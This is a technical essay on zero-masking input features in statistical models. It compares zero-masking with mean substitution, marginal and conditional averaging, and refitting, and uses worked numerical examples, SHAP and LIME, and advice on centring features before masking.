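# Zero-masking an input feature as a substitute for averaging over it

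## What it means to predict without a feature

Zero-masking is a way to find out how much a statistical model relies on one of its inputs, or features. In a model that predicts the cost of a patient's treatment, the features might include age, income or blood pressure. An analyst takes a fitted model, sets one feature to zero, leaves the others unchanged and records the prediction. If the prediction barely changes, the model made little use of that feature in that case. If zeroing the feature increases the model's errors across a whole data set, the feature carried useful information about the outcome.

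When analysts predict without a feature, they usually want the model's average prediction over the values the feature might have taken. Zero-masking is a shortcut that runs the model once instead of many times, and under some conditions it gives the same number as averaging.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that most machine learning models cannot make a prediction from a partial input, so anyone who withholds a feature has to choose a convention for doing it. Leaving the cell empty does not work in a formula that multiplies the cell by a coefficient. Filling it with zero does not mark the feature as missing, because the model treats the zero as an actual reading, such as a blood pressure of zero.

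*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) requires, at a minimum, that a prediction made without a feature not change when the feature's value changes. Blurring part of an image, as some explanation methods do, fails this test because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels. Many conventions for removing a feature pass the test, but their predictions can differ greatly.

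### Five definitions

A model f predicts an outcome Y from two features. X1 and X2 stand for the features, which vary from case to case, and x1 and x2 stand for their values in one particular case. The task is to predict Y from x2 without using feature 1.

The expectation E[X1] is the average of X1 over the whole population. The conditional expectation E[X1 | X2 = x2] is the average over only those cases in which X2 has the value x2. Two features are independent if the distribution of one is the same whatever value the other takes, and then the two averages are equal. Correlation, a number r between −1 and 1, measures how closely two features follow a straight line. Independent features have correlation 0, although a correlation of 0 does not guarantee independence. Centring a feature means subtracting its mean from every value, so that its average becomes zero.

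With this in hand, "the prediction without feature 1" can mean any of the following:

- The zero-masked prediction, f(0, x2).
- Mean substitution, f(E[X1], x2), which puts the feature's average value in place of its actual one.
- The marginal average, E[f(X1, x2)]. Here X1 runs over its own distribution while x2 stays fixed, whatever link exists between the two. In practice one copies values of X1 from other rows of the data into the case at hand and averages the resulting predictions.
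- The conditional average, E[f(X1, x2) | X2 = x2]. Here X1 runs only over the values it takes when X2 equals x2.
- The refitted model, g(x2), which the analyst trains from scratch on X2 alone. Its target is E[Y | X2 = x2], the expected outcome given the remaining feature.

The first four methods use the same model f and differ only in the replacement distribution for the missing feature. Lin and colleagues write fixed replacement values, marginal averages and conditional averages as a single formula, an average of f over that distribution. A fixed value such as zero is the special case in which the distribution puts all its weight on one point. Refitting, by contrast, discards f. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) observe in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that retraining makes the explanation depend on the model-fitting procedure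 as well as the data.

### Why the conditional average matches a refit

Averaging an old model and training a new one are connected through the regression function, m(x1, x2) = E[Y | X1 = x1, X2 = x2], which is the true expected outcome given both features. It has the smallest average squared error of any prediction rule, so a model trained on squared error is an attempt to estimate it. For the same reason, a model trained on X2 alone is an attempt to estimate E[Y | X2 = x2].

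The law of total expectation ties the two targets together:

E[Y | X2 = x2] = E[m(X1, X2) | X2 = x2]

The left side is the refit target, and the right side is the conditional average of the regression function. To see why they agree, suppose that among all cases with a certain x2, 70% have a low value of X1 and an average outcome of 10, and 30% have a high value of X1 and an average outcome of 20. Weighting the two group averages by group size gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. Averaging the outcomes of all these cases directly, as a refit on X2 would, gives the same number.

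The weights must be the probabilities of low and high X1 given this x2. If low and high values of X1 are equally common in the whole population, the marginal average of the same regression function is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, but a model refit without X1 need not predict 15 at this x2.

Covert and colleagues use the same relationship for classifiers. If a separate model for each set of features is optimal, its predicted class probabilities equal the full model's probabilities averaged over the conditional distribution. A model refit on finite data only approximates its target, as does the original model, so the equality is exact for the targets but approximate for the two trained models.

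### A running example

Let Y = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation r. The average of X1 given X2 = x2 is then r·x2. Suppose the fitted model matches this rule exactly, so f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2. The five predictions without feature 1 are as follows.

| Prediction without feature 1 | General r | r = 0 | r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
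| Zero-masked | x2 | x2 | x2 |
| Mean substitution | x2 | x2 | x2 |
| Marginal average | x2 | x2 | x2 |
| Conditional average | (1 + r)·x2 | x2 | 1.9·x2 |
| Refitted model (target) | (1 + r)·x2 | x2 | 1.9·x2 |

The first three rows need only the mean of X1, which is zero. The conditional average replaces the missing x1 with its expected value given x2, which is r·x2, so the prediction is r·x2 + x2. Refitting without X1 gives the same slope because the coefficient on X2 then includes the part of X1's effect that X2 can predict. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the two-feature normal case for arbitrary means, variances and coefficients, and their conditional effect of feature 2 reduces to (1 + r)·x2 under the values used here.

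All five definitions agree when the features are independent, but at r = 0.9 they fall into two groups. For a case with x2 = 2, zero-masking gives 2 and refitting estimates 3.8, a large difference even though the model contains no error. A case with x2 = 2 typically has an x1 of about 1.8, and the zero-masked prediction leaves that information out. Researchers disagree about whether it should, and so about which of the two averages an explanation should report.

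### The chain from zero to a refit

One can line up the five definitions so that each equals the next under a single condition:

f(0, x2) = f(E[X1], x2) = E[f(X1, x2)] = E[f(X1, x2) | X2 = x2] = E[Y | X2 = x2]

The first equality, between zero-masking and mean substitution, holds only if the feature is centred. If X1 in the example had mean 5 instead of 0, zero-masking would still give x2, but mean substitution would give 5 + x2.

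The step from the mean to the marginal average requires linearity. When only one feature is missing, the model just has to be affine in that feature, meaning that with the other features fixed, the prediction is a constant plus a slope times the feature. The step fails for the model x1² + x2, where X1 has mean 0 and variance 1. Mean substitution gives x2, but the average of X1² is 1, so the marginal average is 1 + x2.

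The marginal average equals the conditional average when the removed feature is independent of the others, and this is the equality that fails in the table above. The last step, from the conditional average to the refit target, requires an accurate model. If the fitted model had learned a slope of 0.8 on X1 instead of the true slope of 1, its conditional average at r = 0.9 would be 1.72·x2, while the refit target would be 1.9·x2.

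Zero-masking gives the marginal average if the first two conditions hold, regardless of correlation, but using it to imitate a refit relies on all four. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, since two failures can cancel, but it would be unwise to count on that.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) contains a well-known statement of the two middle links. The paper introduced SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint payoff. Lundberg and Lee follow the chain in the opposite direction, from the conditional average towards the mean, and they do it for any set of missing features. Their equation 9 defines the prediction from a subset of features as the model's expected output given those features. Equation 10 rewrites this as an average over the missing features,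 conditional on the known ones. Equation 11 drops the conditioning and averages over the missing features' own distribution, with the note "assume feature independence". Equation 12 moves the average inside the model, so that the missing features take their mean values, with the note "assume model linearity".

Lundberg and Lee call independence and linearity "optional assumptions" that simplify the computation, and they join the last two steps with approximation signs without estimating the error in either. Mean substitution is not a general approximation to the conditional average, though a reader who remembers only the final formula could easily take it for one. At r = 0.9 in the running example, it is off by nearly half. Covert and colleagues, two of whom wrote the SHAP paper, write more bluntly that the pair of assumptions "rarely holds in practice", particularly for the complex models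 that people most want to explain. They still grant that the pair provides some justification for methods that fill in default values.

Equation 12 only gets as far as the feature's mean. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (Angelis, Quinzan and colleagues, 2023) takes the remaining step to zero, using zero-masking to test which time series drive a target series. It argues that for a model with a linear structure, evaluating the model at the feature's mean is enough, and that this mean is zero because its authors centred the data beforehand.

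### Which methods do what, and at what cost

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues sort 26 explanation methods partly by how each one removes features. All five definitions have users:

- Occlusion, which blanks out parts of an image and records the change in the prediction, sets the removed inputs to zero. So does RISE, which averages predictions over many random masks.
- The image version of LIME, which fits a simple additive model to the predictions on altered inputs, fills in a default value chosen by the user, such as grey. The mean is one possible default.
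- Permutation tests, which measure how much a model's error grows when a feature's values no longer belong to their own cases, use the marginal distribution.
- SAGE, a Shapley-value method for a model's performance over a whole data set, takes the conditional average as its definition.
- Feature ablation, also known as leave-one-covariate-out, trains a new model without the feature.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional average, but according to Covert and colleagues, the SHAP software uses the marginal average by default. Readers therefore cannot tell from a published SHAP value alone which average it is based on.

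INVASE, another method in the survey, also replaces removed features with zeros, but it differs from zero-masking because its model is trained on inputs with such zeros and learns to treat a zero as a sign of a missing value. Covert and colleagues show that a model trained this way can approximate the conditional average if the choice of features to hide does not depend on the data. INVASE's choice does depend on the data, which they note may spoil the approximation. An ordinary model, without this training, treats a zero as it would any other feature value.

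Marginal averaging takes orders of magnitude more computation than zero-masking or mean substitution. Zero-masking and mean substitution each take one model call per prediction, though mean substitution also needs a single pass over the data to find the mean. A marginal average takes one call for every sampled value. In their experiments, Covert and colleagues used 512 samples per average for a census data set and for images of handwritten digits, and 372 for a breast cancer data set, the size of its training split. Removing each of 100 features in turn from 10,000 cases takes a million calls with zero-masking and 512 million with marginal averaging over 512 samples.

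The conditional average also needs many calls to the model, and it needs a way to sample X1 given x2. Selecting the data rows that match x2 works poorly when features are continuous or numerous. Lin and colleagues describe the available estimation procedures as more complex and error-prone than those for the other two averages. One way to avoid the sampling is to train a single additional model to reproduce the original model's predictions from partial inputs, as Covert and colleagues did in their experiments.

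Refitting requires a training run for every set of features that the analyst wants to remove. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, note that removing features one at a time requires only one set per feature, whereas an exact Shapley value requires every possible subset, which is more than a million for 20 features. Even one training run per feature can be too many. The procedure of Angelis and colleagues would ordinarily fit new regressions for each candidate cause, but zero-masking reduces this to two regressions in total.

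## Choose which average the masked prediction should stand for

In a linear model, zero-masking a centred feature gives the marginal average even when that feature is correlated with others, but the result can be far from the conditional average.

For f(x1, x2) = a + b1·x1 + b2·x2 with x1 centred, zero-masking x1 gives a + b2·x2, while the conditional average is a + b1·E[X1 | X2 = x2] + b2·x2.

If the model uses x1 at all, setting x1 to zero gives the same prediction as averaging over X1 given x2 only where the expected value of X1 given x2 is zero. Zero-masking is therefore right in every case only if that expected value is zero for every value of X2.

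This requirement is stricter than zero correlation but looser than independence. If X2 is standard normal and X1 = X2² − 1, the two features are uncorrelated, but X1 equals 3 whenever x2 is 2, so zero is a bad substitute there. If X1 instead always has the same magnitude as X2 but a coin toss decides its sign, the features are dependent, yet X1 averages zero at every x2 and zero-masking is exact. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, that the two averages agree only when all features are mutually independent. Mutual independence is necessary to guarantee agreement for every possible model, but not for a linear model.

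The two averages can differ even when the model ignores one of its features. Suppose f(x1, x2) = x2, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and we mask x2 while x1 stays known. Zero-masking gives 0, and so does the marginal average, because X2 averages 0 over the population. The conditional average is 0.9·x1, which is 1.8 when x1 = 2.

Both answers are calculated correctly. The model doesn't use x1, so x1 doesn't affect the marginal average. But anyone who knows x1 can predict x2, and therefore the model's output, fairly well. Guessing 0.9·x1 gives a root-mean-square error of 0.44, compared with 1 for always guessing 0.

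### The exact conditional answer for a linear model

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, derive the conditional average of a linear model for any set of masked features. Write K for the known features and M for the masked ones. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the averaging moves inside the model:

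E[f(X) | X_K = x_K] = f(x_K, E[X_M | X_K = x_K])

The right-hand side is a single model call that replaces each masked feature with its expected value given the known features, whereas zero-masking replaces it with zero. As with mean substitution, if only one feature is masked, the two sides are equal if the model is affine in that feature.

For two normal features with means μ1 and μ2 and standard deviations σ1 and σ2, the value to put in for a masked x2 is μ2 + r·(σ2/σ1)·(x1 − μ1). With both means at 0 and both standard deviations at 1, this is r·x1, hence the 0.9·x1 above. Suppose age has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, blood pressure has mean 120 and standard deviation 15, and their correlation is 0.6. For a 70-year-old patient, the formula gives 120 + 0.6 × 1.5 × 20 = 138, whereas zero-masking on centred data puts in the mean, 120.

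When the features are not normally distributed, the analyst has to estimate the expected value, for instance by regressing the masked feature on the others. Aas and colleagues caution that getting a good estimate is generally not straightforward.

### The case for the marginal average

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal average is the right target, not just a convenient approximation to the conditional one. They distinguish the features of a real person or object from the numbers entered into the program. Age and blood pressure are linked in real people, but entering a different age into the program doesn't change the blood pressure input.

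Setting an input is therefore an intervention in Judea Pearl's sense, meaning an outside change that removes a variable's usual dependence on the others. When an analyst fixes some inputs this way, the remaining inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution, and the expected output is the marginal average. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world, because it uses only the causal relation between the program's inputs and its output. Many later papers call the marginal average "interventional" for this reason.

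Their main example is the model f(x1, x2) = x1 with two binary features that always have the same value. The conditional average given x2 is x2, so x2 appears to determine the prediction, and a Shapley value built on such averages gives x2 part of the credit. The marginal average is 1/2 whatever x2 is, so x2 gets no credit. Janzing and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to try to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately, as Aas and colleagues do.

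They also ran an experiment on linear functions of three and ten normally distributed features. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew the covariances and most of the coefficients at random, but set one coefficient to zero in the three-feature case and three in the ten-feature case. They computed Shapley values under both averages and compared them with what they took to be the true contribution of feature j, its coefficient times (x_j − E[X_j]). The marginal values were closer to this contribution, and were most precise for the features with a zero coefficient.

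The choice of benchmark determined this result in advance. In a linear function, the coefficient times (x_j − E[X_j]) is exactly the change in the prediction when the marginal average replaces x_j, so the marginal values could differ from it only through sampling error. The experiment shows that conditional values differ from marginal ones when features are correlated, but it provides no evidence about which of the two an analyst should choose.

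### The case for the conditional average

Aas and colleagues argue instead that a prediction from some of the features should be as close as possible to the model's full output, given only those features' values. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. They point out that real features are very rarely independent, so the marginal average leaves out information that the known features carry about the missing ones.

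Their simulations compared Kernel SHAP, which uses the marginal average, with several methods that estimate the conditional distribution. With a linear model and three normally distributed features, Kernel SHAP worked well at zero correlation, but every conditional method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a model built from decision trees, the mean absolute error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for the best conditional method.

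The objection to the rival experiment applies here too. Aas and colleagues scored every method against Shapley values they had defined by the conditional average, so a marginal method was bound to do worse as correlation rose. Their results are still useful to anyone who has already chosen the conditional average, because they show how little correlation it takes for the marginal shortcut to do worse than conditional methods.

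They also applied both approaches to a model of mortgage default with 28 features drawn from customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under the marginal method. Nobody knows the true contributions, but a bank explaining its decision to that customer would give opposite reasons depending on which average it used.

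Covert and colleagues defend the conditional average using probability theory. They treat a prediction from some of the features as an estimate of the outcome given those features, and require these estimates to be compatible with each other and with the distribution of the data. They prove that for any full model and any data distribution, only the conditional average meets this requirement. Zero-masking is compatible only with data in which the masked features are always zero.

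A model with a product term shows this kind of contradiction. Let f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, with the same two features at correlation 0.9. The model's average prediction over all cases is 0.9. With x1 masked, the marginal average is 0 for every x2, so the partial predictions average 0 instead of 0.9. The conditional average is 0.9·x2², which averages 0.9, the same as the full predictions. Covert and colleagues add that compatible predictions are not necessarily correct.

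The two arguments are about different quantities. Janzing and colleagues define Y as the program's output and say explicitly that it is not a property of the outside world. Covert and colleagues treat the output as an estimate of something in the world, so it has to obey the rules for such estimates. Someone who accepts either starting point has little reason to be persuaded by the other side's proof.

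Benchmarks that remove features can't settle which average to use, because they also have to choose a removal method. Covert and colleagues showed this on 100 images of handwritten digits. They deleted the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured the classifier's loss, so a higher score meant a better explanation. When the test deleted pixels by setting them to zero, Shapley explanations made with zeros scored 10.29 and those made with an approximate conditional average scored 4.44. When the test used the approximate conditional average instead, the explanations made with zeros scored 0.47 and the others scored 3.15.

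### Ignored features and impossible inputs

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out the standard objections to conditional and marginal averages. Conditional averages can credit a feature that the model does not use, and marginal averages evaluate the model on combinations of values that cannot occur.

Covert and colleagues concede that conditional averages give credit to features the model doesn't use, and that this may confuse users. They reply that the credit reflects the information a feature carries, which is sometimes what users want to know, for example when they are looking for bias. The problem also depends on how many features are masked. If an analyst masks only x1 in the model f = x2, both averages return x2, and x1 gets no credit. It gets credit only in calculations that also mask x2, such as Shapley values.

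When the analyst masks one feature at a time, the conditional average instead makes a feature the model uses look less important. Replacing x2 with 0.9·x1 changes the predictions by a root-mean-square of only 0.44, compared with 1 for replacing it with zero. The model may therefore rely heavily on a feature even when the conditional average shows a small change, because other features carry the same information.

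When features are strongly correlated, a marginal average includes many combinations of values that rarely occur in real cases. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, cases with x1 = 2 have x2 values centred on 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. The zero-masked input (2, 0) is more than four standard deviations from that centre, and about 83% of the values that a marginal average would draw for x2 fall outside the range that holds 95% of these cases.

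How much harm unlikely inputs do depends on the model. A formula known to be linear has the same slope everywhere, so they do no harm. A flexible model had no training data near such inputs, so its output there may be arbitrary. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) cites earlier findings that marginal averaging inflates the apparent importance of correlated features for this reason. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) warn that an adversary can also exploit unlikely inputs to hide a model's bias from the explanation, but they still keep the marginal average as a source of insight into the model.

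Defenders of the marginal average can reply that a program has an output for every input, and that its behaviour on unusual inputs is part of what it computes. They can also point out, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) does, that a conditional average inherits estimation errors.

Recent work has not settled on a convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for it, warns that marginal values mislead when features are highly dependent. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for tree models, default to the marginal average.

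The conditional average also doesn't solve every problem that correlation causes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two nearly interchangeable features have equal effects, their ranking is unstable under either average. If their effects differ, conditional values can distinguish them.

### Match the average to the question

Michiels and colleagues hold that both averages are valid and serve different people. They imagine a risk model that uses only the first of two correlated features. In a court, the first feature is a previous reoffence and the second is race. A convict who asks how the program calculated its score should learn that race played no part, which is the marginal answer. In a hospital, the first feature is a high heart rate and the second is obesity. They argue that the explanation should give obesity some of the credit for a predicted heart attack, because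 losing weight could lower the heart rate.

The conditional average can't establish the causal link in the hospital example, because it reflects association, whatever its source. If some third factor caused both the obesity and the fast heart rate, obesity would get the same credit, but losing weight might not help. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that association and causation differ, and use the conditional average because the causal relations among features are often unknown.

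*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) argues that no single definition of an irrelevant feature is correct, and it sorts fairness criteria by the kind of irrelevance each one requires. The risk model in the court example passes a test of whether the program uses race, because its formula does not depend on race. It fails demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of race, because race is correlated with the feature that the model does use. The marginal average shows whether the model uses race, and the conditional average shows whether its predictions are associated with race.

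To learn what the model computes, an analyst should therefore use the marginal average. Zero-masking gives this average if the feature is centred and the model is linear in it. To learn what information a feature carries about the outcome, an analyst should use the conditional average, and also needs an accurate model. If that model is linear, the masked feature should be replaced with its expected value given the other features. Zero will do only if that expected value is zero in every case.

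## Centre the feature and check that the model is linear in it

If the marginal average is the target, zero-masking gives exactly the right answer when the feature averages zero and the model is affine in it. Such a model has the form

f(x1, x2) = a(x2) + b(x2)·x1

where x1 is the feature to mask and x2 stands for all the others. The proof takes two lines:

E[f(X1, x2)] = a(x2) + b(x2)·E[X1]

f(0, x2) = a(x2)

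When E[X1] is zero, the right-hand sides are equal.

The functions a and b can have any shape, because x2 stays fixed while X1 varies. The model may therefore multiply the masked feature by unmasked ones, so a linear regression that contains products of different features still qualifies. For example, if f = 10 + x2² + 3·x1·x2 and x2 = 2, the prediction is 14 + 6·x1. This averages 14 if X1 averages zero, and zero-masking also gives 14.

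When the mean of X1 is not zero, the zero-masked prediction differs from the average by b(x2)·E[X1], the slope times the mean. In a model with product terms, the slope varies with x2, so no single correction works for every prediction.

### What zero removes from raw data

Suppose a model adds 0.5 units to its prediction for every centimetre of a person's height, and heights average 170 cm. For someone 172 cm tall, height contributes 86 units. Setting the height to zero removes all 86. Averaging over the population's heights removes only 1, because the average height still contributes 85.

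The result of zero-masking raw data depends on where the unit of measurement has its zero. For example, suppose a temperature feature has a slope of 0.5 per degree, a mean of 18 °C and a reading of 20 °C. Zero-masking removes 10 units from the prediction if the feature is in degrees Celsius and about 147 if it is in kelvins. Averaging removes 1 unit in both cases.

For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's Shapley value as its slope times (value − mean), which is 1 for the height above. Aas and colleagues give the same formula but add the contributions to a different starting point. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's intercept. If the intercept is −20 and height is the only feature, the model predicts 66 for this person, but their method gives −20 + 1 = −19. Aas and colleagues start from the intercept plus each slope times its feature's mean, which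 is 65 here, and 65 + 1 gives the correct 66. The two starting points are the same when the features are centred.

Gradient × input, which Sarpong and Commey describe as one of the sensible attribution methods that need the least computation, multiplies a feature's value by the model's slope at that point. For height it gives 86, the same as zero-masking. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) describes zero filling as appealing in that the missing value then contributes nothing to a regression model. But an average person's height contributes 85 units, and zero filling removes those too. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, usually uses zero as its baseline because people typically consider it neutral, but a height of 0 cm is not neutral.

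### Centre before fitting, or put in the mean afterwards

Centring costs nothing in a linear model with an intercept. If μ is the mean of X1, then

c + b·x1 = (c + b·μ) + b·(x1 − μ)

A least-squares fit on centred data makes the same predictions as a fit on raw data, because the slope stays the same and the intercept changes to account for the mean. For this reason, *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a study of prediction rules that people try to game, assumes centred data without loss of generality.

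Centring a feature changes the fit if the model has no intercept to absorb the feature's mean. If the model contains a product x1·x2, it also needs a separate term for x2 to keep the same fit after centring x1, because x1·x2 equals (x1 − μ)·x2 + μ·x2, where μ is the mean of x1. Even with that term, centring can change the predictions if the fitting method penalises large slopes, as ridge regression does, because centring changes the slope on x2 and therefore its penalty.

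Neural networks can compensate for a shift in their inputs in the same way. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network to classify handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to offset the change. The second network made identical predictions from pixels between −1 and 0. Explanation methods that measured each pixel against zero gave different explanations for the two networks, because zero was black in the first encoding and white in the second.

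One of those methods, integrated gradients, adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the actual one. It gave the same explanation for both networks when the reference was a uniform image with the darkest pixel value in the data. That reference failed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a checkered pattern, which added different constants to different pixels. A reference made of each pixel's mean would have passed both tests, because adding a constant to a pixel shifts its mean by the same amount.

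A model already fitted on raw data therefore needs no refit. Its inputs can stay in their original units, with the masked feature set to its mean, 170 cm, instead of zero. Centring the data and then feeding it to the old model would be a mistake, because the model would receive a height of 172 cm as 2 cm.

### Where preprocessing moves the zero

Many pipelines standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then represents the average, but only if the analyst masks after this step. Suppose heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the analyst sets a height to zero before standardising, it becomes (0 − 170)/10 = −17. The slope per standard deviation is 5, so the prediction is 85 units below the marginal average, exactly as it would be without standardising. Scaling a feature to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help either, because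 zero is then the smallest value in the data.

The mean of a yes/no column coded as 1 and 0 is the share of ones. If 30% of patients have diabetes and diabetes adds 10 points to a risk score, it adds 3 points on average. Setting the column to zero adds no points, because zero means the patient doesn't have diabetes. *MINTY* (2023), a paper on rule-based models that avoid filling in missing values, notes that users of clinical risk scores often enter 0 for a missing binary variable, and cites the APACHE family of scores as an example. It also proves that when the outcome is linear with non-negative coefficients, filling in zeros can leave even a model with the true coefficients with an expected squared error above a fixed minimum.

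A categorical feature usually takes up one 0/1 column per category (one-hot encoding). Analysts often drop one of these columns and treat its category as the reference. Setting the remaining columns to zero then moves every case into the reference category. Suppose three regions contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the cases and add 0, 10 and 20 units to the prediction. With the first region as the reference, setting the columns to zero makes the region's contribution 0 units, but its average contribution is 7. If the encoding keeps all three columns, a row of zeros belongs to no region. Entering the shares, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in the columns gives the exact marginal average if the model is linear in them. The analyst has to replace all the columns together, because any left unchanged may still reveal the region.

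A word count of zero means that the text lacks the word. The text version of LIME, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, removes a word by setting its count to zero, so it gives the prediction for a text without that word. For a rare word, the mean count is close to zero, so this is nearly the same prediction as averaging over the count would give. For a word that occurs 8 times in an average document and has a slope of 0.1, the two predictions differ by 0.8. An analyst who wants to know what the model would predict without the word should keep the zero, but shouldn't report the result as an average.

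Neural networks for text usually turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a list of zeros need not correspond to any word. *What made you do this?* (2018) masked a randomly chosen word, measured how much the prediction changed, and repeated this 10,000 times. The changes averaged −0.0007 (standard deviation 0.013) when the replacement was the mean embedding of the whole vocabulary, and −0.0007 (standard deviation 0.018) when it was drawn at random from the data. Using a zero embedding or deleting the word changed the predictions more. This is decent evidence that the mean is a better substitute for random draws than zero is, at least in that model. But the comparison pools the changes across words, so the mean and random draws could still give different results for any particular word.

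For images, the relevant mean is each pixel's average over the data set. Lundberg and Lee describe a version of LIME that instead fills a masked patch with the average of neighbouring pixels. That average depends on the image and equals the pixel's mean over the data set only by coincidence.

The training mean can also go out of date. Suppose the training data had an average height of 170 cm and the model now scores a population that averages 174 cm. The pipeline still subtracts 170, so the "centred" column averages 4, and zero-masking gives a prediction 2 units below the current marginal average. Zero still represents the average person in the training data, which may be the comparison the analyst wants. To compare with the current population instead, the analyst can set the centred feature to 4. If heights rose only because the measuring device was recalibrated, it is better to correct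 the readings, since the unmasked predictions are wrong too.

Missing values can distort the mean. According to the imputation review, the usual practice is to average the complete cases. If tall people leave the height question blank more often than short people, that average is too low.

### Check for linearity on the right output

Centring a feature makes zero-masking it identical to mean substitution in any model, linear or not. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this in a proof about relational databases. It first shows that computing a column's exact Shapley value is #P-hard (at least as hard as a large class of counting problems) when zeros replace the excluded columns. It then extends the result to means by adding a sign-reversed copy of every row and another copy filled with zeros. This makes every numerical column average zero,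 so the original proof applies unchanged.

Setting a feature to its mean gives the marginal average of the model's output if the model is linear in that feature. Without linearity, even the correct mean can give a different result. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how fixed replacements, whether zeros or mean pixel values, can make a model misclassify inputs that still contain the relevant features. Researchers measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean data and on masked data.

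A model can be linear in one of its outputs but not in another. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, is linear in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), but not in the probability p. Suppose the log-odds are 2 + x1, where X1 is +2 or −2 with equal chances. Zero-masking gives log-odds of 2, which is the correct average. The corresponding probability is 0.88, but the correct average probability is 0.74, the mean of the two possible values, 0.98 and 0.50. An analyst can therefore use zero-masking on the log-odds of this model but has to average the probabilities. Sarpong and Commey define a classifier's output as the score before its conversion to a probability. For logistic regression, that score is the log-odds, so zero-masking works on it.

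Three calls per case can test whether a model with no readable formula is linear in a feature. Two calls use different values of the feature and the third uses their midpoint, with the other features held fixed. If the model is affine in the feature, the prediction at the midpoint equals the average of the other two. A single clear failure rules out linearity, but a few passes don't establish it, because the model may curve elsewhere. Linearity only matters over the range of values that the feature actually takes. Decision trees generally fail the test because their predictions are flat between thresholds and jump at them. How much a failure matters depends on how strongly the model curves.

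### Columns computed from the masked feature

Analysts often add columns calculated from a feature, such as its square or logarithm. The model may then be linear in its columns but not in the feature.

If f = c + b·x1 + d·x1², where X1 has mean 0 and variance σ², setting the raw input to zero makes both the linear and squared terms zero and gives c. The marginal average is c + d·σ², because the average of X1² is the variance. With d = 2 and σ² = 9, zero-masking gives a result 18 units too low. The imputation review lists understating the variance of the data as a drawback of mean filling. Here, a single fixed value has no variance, so the prediction loses the entire d·σ² term.

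The remedy is to centre the squared column too, subtracting its mean, σ², before fitting the model, so that the column holds x1² − σ². Setting both columns to zero then gives the exact marginal average, because the model is linear in the two columns and each averages zero. This holds even though no value of x1 could produce the row (0, 0), since its square would have to equal both 0 and σ². The analyst must mask both columns, because the squared column alone still determines how far x1 is from its mean.

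If a model is linear in the logarithm of a feature, centring the logarithm and setting it to zero gives the exact average prediction. Suppose incomes are 20,000 or 80,000 with equal probability, and the model adds 10 units every time income doubles. The mean income is 50,000, but the mean logarithm corresponds to an income of 40,000, so setting raw income to its mean makes the prediction about 3.2 units too high.

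A product of the masked feature and an unmasked one needs different treatment. If x1 and x2 both have mean 0 and variance 1, the column x1·x2 has a mean equal to their correlation r. When only x1 is masked, x2 stays fixed, so the product's average is x2·E[X1] = 0. An analyst who centres the product column separately and then sets it to zero in effect sets the product to r instead of 0. It is better to set x1 to zero and recompute the product.

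### In an additive model, drop the component

An additive model gives each feature a function of its own and adds up the results:

f(x1, x2) = c + h1(x1) + h2(x2)

The functions can be as curved as needed to fit the data. Averaging over X1 replaces h1(x1) with the constant E[h1(X1)], whereas setting x1 to zero replaces it with h1(0), and the two generally differ. For example, a model of electricity demand might contain the term h1(x1) = x1², where x1 is the temperature minus its mean, because both heating and cooling use power. If the temperature has a variance of 25, this term averages 25 but equals 0 at the mean temperature. Zero-masking would therefore substitute the demand at the mean temperature for the average demand.

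So one should centre the component function rather than the input, by averaging h1 over every row of the data, subtracting that average from h1 and adding it to the constant c. The predictions don't change, but dropping h1 now gives the exact marginal average, whatever the function's shape and however strongly the features are correlated. Without centring, the result of dropping h1 is arbitrary. Adding 5 to h1 and subtracting 5 from c would leave every prediction the same but lower the result of dropping h1 by 5.

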